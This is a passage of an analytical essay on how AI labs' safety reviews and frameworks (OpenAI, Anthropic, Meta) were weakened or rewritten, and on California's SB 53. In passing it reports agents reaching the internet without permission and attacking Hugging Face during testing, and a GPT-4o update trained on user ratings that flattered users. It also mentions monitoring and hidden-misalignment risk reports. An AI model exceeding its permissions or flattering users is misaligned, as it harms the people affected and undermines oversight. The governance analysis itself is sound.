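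OpenAI replied that the incident "should never have occurred". It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It also promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests the old rules left some of this unclear. According to Axios, the company is introducing safeguards earlier in development and stressed that the changes were not simply a reaction to the breach.

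Once models can do real damage during testing, a committee that reviews only releases controls a smaller share of the total risk, even if its rules and members stay the same. This gap in review existed before the incident, which does not show that anyone took power away from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

### The launch date comes before the test results

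GPT-4o, in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big opportunity to apply its Preparedness Framework. Its leaders had already set a launch date, and some safety staff felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it, according to three anonymous sources in a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began. The testers completed the evaluations in a single week, despite complaints from employees, and one of the sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

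A fixed launch date weakens the third condition, that the committee gets complete information in time. OpenAI's preparedness team warned SAG that it would have limited time to analyse the results. A fixed date can also weaken the second condition, that the default is to wait. If the tests are unfinished on launch day, somebody has to argue for a delay, when otherwise somebody would have to argue that the tests were complete before the launch could go ahead.

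A representative of the preparedness team said he had foreseen the problem. In April he agreed on a "fallback plan" with company leaders, including Mira Murati. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held rehearsals and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

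The fallback plan was a sensible precaution because it meant OpenAI could reject the new version without cancelling the launch. But the plan would have worked only if the tests had found something alarming, and a short test may miss problems that a longer one would find.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten models like Heron would cause serious harm. A full set of tests detects such a model 90 percent of the time, a one-week version detects it 50 percent, and neither gives false alarms. If Heron passes the full tests, the chance that it would cause serious harm falls to about 1.1 percent. If it passes the one-week version, the chance is about 5.3 percent, just above the 5 percent limit the committee used earlier. The committee should then ask for more testing, but under the fallback plan Heron would launch on time because the tests had found nothing alarming.

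OpenAI denied that it had cut corners. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company had tested the model extensively and held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The preparedness representative said one week had been enough, but he admitted the timing was "squeezed" and recalled the team concluding, "Let's not do it again." Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

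The launch date constrained the review, but it may not have changed the result. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and the Post did not report any severe danger that the tests missed. This was also the first time OpenAI had used the new procedure on a major model, so some confusion was likely.

In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that "release cycles have come down greatly", according to a memo seen by WIRED. Shorter cycles leave less time to investigate an unexpected test result, though they need not make the tests worse, because a company can automate some of them or start earlier.

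### The reviewers' warning loses to other evidence

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the company's decision to launch it.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI considered whether to hold back the update based on those impressions alone, and decided to launch it.

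The decision-makers heard the testers' doubts in time to delay the launch, but such doubts did not by default delay a launch. OpenAI's checks for malicious use could block a release, but it used tests of behaviour such as deception mainly to track progress, and it had no launch test for flattery. Good scores were therefore enough for the update to go ahead unless the testers could turn a vague impression into a convincing case for delay.

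The favourable evidence was also weaker than it looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and the trial measured approval partly through the same kind of rating. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and it then scores well in a trial that uses ratings. The testers' judgement did not depend on those ratings, so it deserved more weight than a simple count of good and bad results would have given it.

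OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for flattery and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. The company had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance, but concluded afterwards that no launch is small. Its 2026 decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behaviour is consistent with these promises.

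An ordinary mistake explains this case at least as well as a loss of power does. OpenAI does not say the testers ever had the right to block an update, so they may have had no such power to lose. A company also can't cancel every launch that strikes a few testers as odd. The evidence of erosion would be much stronger if managers had rejected similar warnings over a long series of launches and the testers had proved right.

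### The company dissolves or merges its safety teams

A committee depends on the staff who run tests and follow up strange results. If those staff leave, the committee's information may get worse, which weakens the third condition. If the remaining staff report to someone responsible for finishing the model, they may also find it harder to object, which weakens the fourth.

The *OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of dissolving four safety teams in about two years. The teams did different kinds of work, and OpenAI disputes its account of the last one.

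| Team | Main work | What happened | Where the work or staff went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI far more capable than humans | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, after its two leaders resigned | Other parts of the company |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for highly capable AI | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024, when its leader resigned | Other teams; the chief economist took over part of the work |
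| Mission Alignment | Explaining OpenAI's mission to employees and the public | OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 | Other teams; its leader became "chief futurist" |
| Preparedness | Assessing severe risks and designing safeguards | Reportedly disbanded in July 2026, which OpenAI denies | Separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement |

TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment. OpenAI described the team much more modestly, as "a support function" that helped people understand the company's mission, according to Data Phoenix. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* puts its staff at seven. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reports that a spokesperson attributed the disbanding to routine reorganisation and said the staff were doing similar work elsewhere.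 If OpenAI's description is right, disbanding the team had little direct effect on launch reviews.

The Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams also did not decide whether products could launch. Losing them may still have made reviews worse, because research on future dangers helps staff decide what to test. Fortune (2024) reported that part of AGI Readiness's work went to the chief economist, but it did not fully explain where the other staff would go.

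The Preparedness team matters most here because it ran the tests of GPT-4o and prepared SAG for the results. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July (relayed in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI then told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for the different risks all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

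TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that nobody disputes that OpenAI divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. The dispute is over whether that amounts to disbanding Preparedness. TNW worries that no single team now has the whole picture. On OpenAI's account, Jain should have it if the separate leaders tell her what they find.

*OpenAI Report Card* places the breakup of the team just before the Hugging Face incident, but the Financial Times places it afterwards. If the newspaper is right, the breakup can't have caused the incident.

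In July 2026 Chen also put OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose job became vice president of research and safety. He argued that they needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics said that a safety team inside the research division has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. Both arguments are plausible. Safety staff who work alongside the engineers may hear about Heron's flaw sooner, but they then have to report it to a boss who is also responsible for getting Heron finished.

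A team can lose much of its staff even if the company keeps the team's name. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained that August. His estimate covered more than the staff who reviewed launches. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had taken over Preparedness in July 2024, later stepped down and became an intern at the company, according to Obsolete. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and a former leader of AI safety teams also left in 2026.

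The changes at OpenAI fit an ordinary reorganisation as well as they fit a loss of reviewers' influence over releases. The company slowed work on Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the July reorganisation, and Jain publicly explained the decision to shelve the model. TNW also gives a good argument for splitting up a central team, which is that people may file warnings with it instead of acting on them.

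OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 raises a more direct concern about the fourth condition, that nobody can punish reviewers for objecting. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said the company told him, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that another of the three, Mikita Balesni, denied leaking the company's intellectual property. Jasmine Wang, the third, warned that the firings would make other staff afraid to speak.

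OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," it said in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It added that it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

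The public evidence does not show which account is right. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who believe the researchers may hesitate to report a problem. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the evidence, but it could reduce employees' fear by letting someone independent examine it.

### A questionnaire or a program replaces the reviewer

Before 2025, Meta's product teams could not send an update to billions of users until human assessors had approved it. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for launch. The team would then check for itself that it had met the requirements.

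This weakens the second condition. A launch used to need a person's approval, but under the new rule it can go ahead unless something sends it to a person. The change may also weaken the first condition, because product teams could choose whether to request a manual review, according to a slide that Allyn and Bond describe. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, pointed out that the company judges these teams partly on how quickly they launch, and said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises.

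Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, auditing those decisions, and keeping human experts for new and complex issues. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, went further, telling IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said that the system would apply rules people had written in advance, and that people would assess any issue the system flagged or its rules did not cover.

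Sherman's distinction is reasonable. If every product must delete certain data after a fixed period, a program may enforce the rule more reliably than a tired reviewer. But someone still has to recognise when a product raises a problem the rules don't cover. If the questionnaire leaves out the problem, or a product team answers carelessly, the program may never send the case to a person.

Audits only partly solve this. Suppose, hypothetically, that Meta carries out 20,000 reviews a year and automates 18,000 of them. If the system wrongly clears 1 percent, 180 products launch with a problem that a person should have considered. An audit of a random 5 percent of the automated decisions would catch, on average, only nine of them. Human reviewers also make mistakes, and they might review the remaining 2,000 cases better if they no longer had to handle all 20,000. Whether automation makes the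 products safer depends on how often the system and the reviewers make mistakes, and Meta has not published those rates in its replies.

By March 2026 Meta had made the approach a central part of its risk programme. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, by Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products (Protti, 2026), says that AI usually makes a first pass while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the hardest cases, with manual processes as a fallback. Protti also argues that the system catches problems while engineers are still writing the code, which would be an advantage over a review just before launch.

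Meta also reduced the number of people available for that fallback. In October 2025 it reportedly cut more than 100 jobs from its privacy and risk teams (Radical Compliance, *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*). *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) gives no number but reports Protti's explanation that technology could now handle routine work. EMARKETER relayed an earlier report by The Information that Meta's privacy teams might lose their authority over launch delays.

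Among the companies considered here, Meta is the clearest case of a review losing power. Human assessors used to have the power to approve product updates, but by default they lost it for most updates. The reviews continued, as Meta's agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required for privacy. Allyn and Bond do not identify a harmful launch caused by the change, so it may have removed much routine work without making users less safe. The change applied to features of Meta's apps, not to the separate process for releasing its most capable AI models. However, Allyn and Bond found that Meta was considering automated reviews for AI safety and risks to young people, where an error could be more serious.

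### Exceptions become normal

A company may have a good reason to waive a requirement once. If nothing goes wrong, the next waiver seems safer, and eventually people may stop thinking of waivers as exceptions. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle accident.

Rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets were supposed to contain hot gas. On several earlier flights, engineers found that gas had damaged the seals, which the design did not allow for. Each time, they analysed the damage and concluded that the risk was acceptable. As the shuttles kept returning safely, the engineers came to expect damage that had once surprised them.

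A formal safeguard lost its force in the same way. In 1985 NASA imposed a launch constraint because of a problem with the seals, so someone had to resolve the problem or waive the constraint before each flight. The manager of the booster project waived it for six flights in a row. The presidential commission on the accident found that the senior officials who approved Challenger's last launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The fifth condition was not met, because the waivers were recorded but did not need approval from a higher authority.

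Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had mostly followed their rules and had not knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. What happened the night before the launch somewhat supports a harsher view. Engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in the cold, and the company's managers reversed that advice after NASA managers challenged it. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A committee with a firm veto could have helped if managers gave in to pressure, but if everyone had gradually come to accept the damage, a committee drawn from the same people might have approved the launch too.

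OpenAI's handling of the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack points more to poor communication than to normalization, which in Vaughan's explanation requires people to know about a problem and come to regard it as acceptable. In late May, staff saw agents reach the internet without permission, yet work continued and a serious incident followed. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July security incident had not understood what the earlier team had seen. Normalization would be a better explanation if other evidence showed that staff knew about the behaviour and had grown used to it.

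A committee may also have little influence from the beginning, in which case its weakness would not count as erosion. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt some formal structures mainly because outsiders expect them. If such a structure would interfere with daily work, the organisation can keep it for legitimacy while the work goes on much as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. This could describe a safety committee that a company presents to regulators and investors but leaves out of its launch planning.

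Two interview studies found something like this in technology companies. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) and *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) each drew on interviews with roughly 25 people who worked on the ethics or responsible use of AI. People in the 2023 study described a gap between their companies' stated policies and their practice. They struggled to get attention when everyone was focused on a product launch, and found it hard to express ethical concerns in the numbers their companies used to measure success. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Those who raised objections often put their careers at some risk.

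The 2021 study found that much responsible AI work was reactive, with companies often acting only after pressure from the press or regulators. The interviews in both studies suggest that workers well beyond OpenAI commonly complain about tight deadlines, a preference for numbers and repeated reorganisations. They cannot show how often these problems change a launch decision, because the samples were small and the evidence came largely from workers' own accounts. Both studies also appeared before the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, so they do not show whether such frameworks have given reviewers more influence.

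## When does rewriting a safety rule weaken it?

Rewriting a safety rule weakens it if the company may now do something the old rule would have prevented, and no equally strict requirement replaces it. A rewrite may instead fix a flaw in the first version, such as a limit that nobody can measure or the omission of a danger that appeared later.

### Five tests for a revision

Five questions help to show whether a revision weakened a rule.

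1. Who approved it? A revision is easier to trust if someone with no stake in the next launch had to agree to it.
2. How close did it come to a launch that the old text would have affected? A company that relaxes a limit while a finished model is waiting has a motive other than safety.
3. Did it raise or lower the bar? The way to find out is to ask what the same model would have needed under each text.
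4. What replaced the deleted duty? A duty to publish a report, for example, does not do the work of a duty to stop.
5. Did the company announce the change? Staff and outsiders can object only to a change they know about.

A bad answer to one question proves little. A late change may correct a mistake that only the new model exposed.

### OpenAI's limits in December 2023

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. Staff would grade each model twice, before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and would develop it further only if it scored high or below.

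These limits were fairly concrete. In cybersecurity, a model rated medium might help hackers carry out key tasks more than twice as fast. A model rated high could develop valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human help. If Heron was still rated high with its safeguards on, OpenAI could not release it, however useful it was.

The 2025 revision changed the standard that Leadership had to apply. It did not take a veto away from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which could only advise Leadership before the revision and still can only advise it now.

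### The April 2025 revision

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Medium risk or below after safeguards | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Less definite |
| Critical level, cybersecurity | Working attacks "across all software projects" | Working attacks on many well-defended critical systems | Stricter |
| Critical level, biology | Included enabling anyone to make a known weapon | Leaves this out | Looser |
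| Critical level, AI research | Fully autonomous research, such as finding a twofold efficiency gain | A superhuman research agent, or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace | Looser |
| Models that survive and copy themselves unaided | Critical | A subject for research, with no limit on release | Looser |
| Persuasion | One of the four categories | Removed | Looser |
| Misaligned models used by staff | Evidence of alignment needed at the critical level | Safeguards also needed at the High level in cybersecurity, before large-scale use | Stricter |
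| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the evaluations | Outsiders test a model if OpenAI thinks it necessary and feasible | Looser |
| Information for the board | Monthly reports, and documents without having to ask | The board's safety committee can demand reports | Looser |

OpenAI had a good reason to abandon the old release test. To grade a model with its safeguards on, staff reran the capability tests, an approach OpenAI called "flawed". A model that refused every dangerous question would score low, even if a user could get the answers by rewording the questions.

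The 2025 version introduced Safeguards Reports, which should produce better evidence, but OpenAI did not replace the old limit with a comparable one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the new version's more sensible structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it notes that the new text generally does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the text "isn't much of a commitment".

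OpenAI removed persuasion because its risks did not fit the new definition of severe harm, and argued that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It said it would rely on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. These measures may limit the damage, but none stops a release. The old text would have barred OpenAI from launching a model as persuasive as someone able to sway a whole country without further safeguards. OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework brought back a related risk, harmful manipulation, but without an effective threshold before launch.

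OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the revision on 15 April 2025, and the framework itself included a list of changes. The next day OpenAI launched o3, which it described as the first launch under version 2. The old limit would probably not have stopped o3, although the timing looks bad. OpenAI wrote in the new framework that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The new wording began to matter later, as OpenAI's models approached the High threshold in biology in June 2025 and it released its first High model in cybersecurity in February 2026.

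### The competitor clause

In 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards after a rival releases a less protected system. The 2023 text had no exception for rivals' actions. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided over the revision, and that some praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival offers an unprotected model that explains how to make a weapon, an attacker whom Heron refuses can use that model instead. Keeping Heron's safeguards at full strength would then inconvenience honest customers while preventing few attacks.

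The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival stops it from becoming the least careful developer, but OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards almost to the rival's level. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 percent of dangerous requests and the rival's block 50 percent. OpenAI could drop to 60 percent if it judged that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A third company with the same clause could drop to 55 percent, so the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for all of them.

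OpenAI would have to acknowledge such a change publicly. But SAG also considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. A dangerous release by a rival could therefore make Heron's safeguards look adequate without OpenAI formally using the clause, which would be less visible.

When OpenAI explained the release of Astra, its first Critical model, it claimed that Astra's safeguards were good enough and did not rely on the clause.

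### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the text again before any of its models reached the Critical level. It had not done so by 7 August 2026, when it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September.

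OpenAI appears to have issued no new version by December 2026, so it released Astra under the 2025 text. A strict reader of that text's halt rule could object that OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had specified safeguards for Critical models, not only the work that fell short of its new security requirements. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating in early August and was specifying the safeguards as it went.

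The dispute is hard to settle because the 2025 framework gives examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI described what Critical models need in *Path to Astra*, two days before the launch. In effect, the company left part of the rule blank and filled it in when a model was nearly ready, without having to amend the framework.

Under the 2023 text, Astra would have needed a medium score in cybersecurity with its safeguards on. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to bypass its refusals, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would catch some of the remaining 8.5 percent. It is uncertain whether the refusals and other safeguards together would have earned Astra a medium score, and the 2025 text did not require OpenAI to determine this.

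The 2023 framework was not always stricter. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. The 2023 framework had already suggested lowering a model's risk by restricting it to trusted users.

OpenAI's reasons for the rewrite suggest tougher rules, at least for training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's view that a document mostly from 2023 no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI wants the new version to cover safeguards throughout training as well as at deployment. Its new monitoring already requires substantial extra computing power, equal to roughly 20 percent of that used by the activity it monitors. It will be important to check whether the final text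 keeps the halt at the Critical level.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), of September 2023, was stricter than OpenAI's framework in one respect. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm until it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in October 2024, March 2025 and May 2025. The last revision, version 2.2 (2025), took effect on 14 May, eight days before Claude Opus 4 launched. It narrowed the security standard that Anthropic was about to apply to that model, so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with privileged access to the model's weights.

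The company may have had a sound reason, since a determined insider is very hard to stop. But if its defences against insiders were not ready, the old wording would have required it to improve them or delay the launch. The change was small, and the company listed it in the policy's changelog, but it still deserves suspicion because it removed a requirement just before a model had to meet it.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the commitment to pause

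Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops the company's promise to stop on its own if it can't make its models safe enough. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Any duty to pause would then apply only when pausing would do the company the least competitive harm.

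Anthropic replaced the old duty with new ones. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals and target dates for its safety work, and Risk Reports, which explain how dangerous it thinks its models are. Outside experts review some of these reports. Anthropic presented the changes as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

The roadmap has produced real work. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to find weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as hundreds of outside testers had together. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October by building an automated system. But the company decides whether it has met its goals and can change them, so the roadmap gives nobody grounds to block a launch.

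Outsiders learn much more from the Risk Reports than they did from a bare promise. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and admits that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. An outside expert can now find a flaw in the argument before or after a launch. Under the old policy, a flaw that left the risk unacceptable would also have obliged Anthropic to stop.

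Anthropic dropped the commitment in the same month it obtained its first Mythos-class models, but it later delayed their release, which suggests that it did not drop the commitment to launch them quickly.

### Later versions of Anthropic's policy

Some later changes strengthened the policy. According to Anthropic, version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and requires the company to brief the trust regularly. The trustees still can't block a release, but they can get an independent opinion that managers might prefer to avoid.

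Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The August Risk Report lists the changes since the previous report, including new thresholds for models that automate AI research and for models that help develop novel biological and chemical weapons. Changing a threshold can matter as much as changing a duty, because a model that no longer meets the threshold doesn't need the safeguards attached to it.

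Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, as relayed by thezvi, also objects that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its main policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which contains nothing binding on internal deployment. If he is right, people who compare only successive versions of the RSP may miss a change, because a company can leave its main policy as it is and make a weaker document the one it has to answer for.

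### The case for rewriting the rules

One of the companies' two main arguments for rewriting their rules is that they wrote the early thresholds before anyone knew how to measure the dangers. OpenAI admitted in 2023 that its risk levels were "speculative", and it later dropped "low" and "medium" because they played no part in its work. A badly drawn threshold can stop a harmless model or let a dangerous one through, so a company that refused to correct it would be putting consistency ahead of safety.

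The other argument is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Heron's successor has a 3 percent chance of causing a disaster and a rival's model has a 6 percent chance. If the rival goes ahead regardless, pausing cuts the combined risk from about 9 percent to 6. But if Heron's company can persuade the rival to copy its safeguards by staying in the lead, and this reduces the rival's risk to 2 percent, the combined risk is about 5 percent, which is lower than if the company pauses.

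The argument therefore depends on how much safer the leader makes everyone else. In the example, staying in front has to cut the rival's risk by more than the 3 points the company's own model adds. A company that wants to keep going has an obvious interest in believing that staying in front cuts the risk by that much.

### The case against

Critics reply that a promise was never binding if a company can drop it once keeping it becomes a disadvantage. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so it could have foreseen that a pause would weaken its position against them. Calvin listed the new RSP among the actions he thought were hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claims about itself.

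That objection is slightly overstated, because a company that has to repeal its promise in public does itself some harm, just as a chief executive does by dismissing a committee. The promise can therefore still stop a launch if the company would gain less from it than it would lose by the repeal.

The companies have also gone further than the measurement argument justifies. It is a good reason to redraw a threshold, but not to delete the duty to stop. A company that can't measure a danger precisely could keep the duty and let a committee judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Only the argument about competitors supports dropping the commitment to pause altogether, and it would apply equally to any other promise that puts a company at a disadvantage because its competitors haven't made it.

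### How the revisions compare

| Revision | Who approved it | Nearest launch | Effect on the bar | What replaced the old duty | Announced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Leadership, on SAG's advice, under the 2023 rules; the board could overrule | o3, one day later; probably unaffected | Mixed, but lower for release | A judgement that safeguards are sufficient | Yes, with a list of changes |
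| OpenAI, announced August 2026 | Not yet known | Astra, 16 days later, under the existing text | Not yet known | Not yet known | The intention only |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | The board, after consulting the LTBT | Claude Opus 4, eight days later; possibly affected | Lower for theft by insiders | A narrower security standard | In the changelog |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | The board, after consulting the LTBT | Mythos, released to partners in April; possibly affected | Lower for pausing, higher for disclosure | Roadmap, Risk Reports and outside review | Yes |
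| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | The board, after consulting the LTBT | Mythos, general release in June; not made easier | Higher | No duty deleted | Yes |

Version 3.0 is the clearest case of a weaker rule, even though Anthropic announced the change and its board had to approve it. The company replaced a duty to stop with duties to plan and explain. Version 2.2 changed much less but came out closer to a launch, so it gives more reason to suspect that the schedule influenced the wording. OpenAI's 2025 revision is harder to judge as a whole, because the company tightened its rules on cybersecurity and internal use but dropped the only limit on release that an outsider could have checked against a score.

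## Can anyone outside the company enforce its safety rules?

California can fine a large AI company for breaking its own published safety rules, but the law rarely requires a company to obey its safety committee. A company may have three separate duties: to have a safety framework, to follow it, and to obey an internal committee. Suppose the framework of the company that makes Heron has a committee give advice but leaves the decision to the chief executive. If the chief executive releases Heron against the committee's advice, the company has still followed its framework, and it had no duty to obey the committee.

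| Source of the duty | Have a framework | Follow it | Obey an internal committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California's law on frontier AI | Yes | Yes | Only if the framework requires it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Only if the framework requires it |
| The EU's code of practice, for companies that sign it | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with California | No | No | Yes, when the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) uses its powers |
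| Consumer protection law | No | Only if the company misled people about it | No |
| Delaware company law | No | Directors may not knowingly break a law that requires it | No |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect at the start of 2026. Its main duties apply to developers of frontier models with annual revenue of about $500 million or more, according to Fortune (2026). The act requires these developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks.

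The framework has to describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reviews safeguards before deciding to deploy a model, and manages the risks of internal use. It must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure the developer does these things. But the law leaves the content of those practices to the developer, so either a committee with a veto or one that only advises would satisfy it.

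SB 53 can make a committee's approval binding only if the company has promised in its framework to wait for that approval. This gives companies a reason to promise less. For OpenAI, that framework is the Frontier Governance Framework, in which the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only makes recommendations. Stricter promises in OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework may not be enforceable under SB 53.

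A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that a large developer must include in this report the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, and any involvement of outside evaluators. Outsiders can compare the report with the framework to see whether the company did what it promised.

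People outside the company can see much less of what happens before a release. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of risks from internal use but keeps them confidential. Large developers must normally report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

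The attack on Hugging Face did not trigger California's SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI has since asked the state to extend the law to models in training or testing and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The change would cover the kind of activity that led to the attack, but it would not require developers to get a committee's permission to run the models.

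### Whistleblowers and penalties under SB 53

SB 53 protects some employees who report a serious danger to public health or safety, or a breach of the law. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a developer may not adopt rules that prevent these employees from making such reports, openly or anonymously. The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a safety tester probably qualifies but a salesperson who overhears something does not. Lawmakers removed contractors from the protection before passing the bill.

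Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A warning may reach the board only after a launch, but managers cannot withhold it indefinitely.

According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a large developer can face a civil penalty if it fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement or does not follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for this penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill.

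A penalty of this size would hardly affect the decision about Heron. The company wanted to go ahead as long as the risk of harm was below 25 percent. A guaranteed fine of $1 million would lower that limit to 24.5 percent, and a guaranteed fine of $10 million would lower it to 20 percent. But a fine is far from certain, because the attorney general has to learn of the breach, decide to sue and win.

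### The Midas Project's complaint about Astra

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the accusation centred on ratings missing from the documents OpenAI published with its models.

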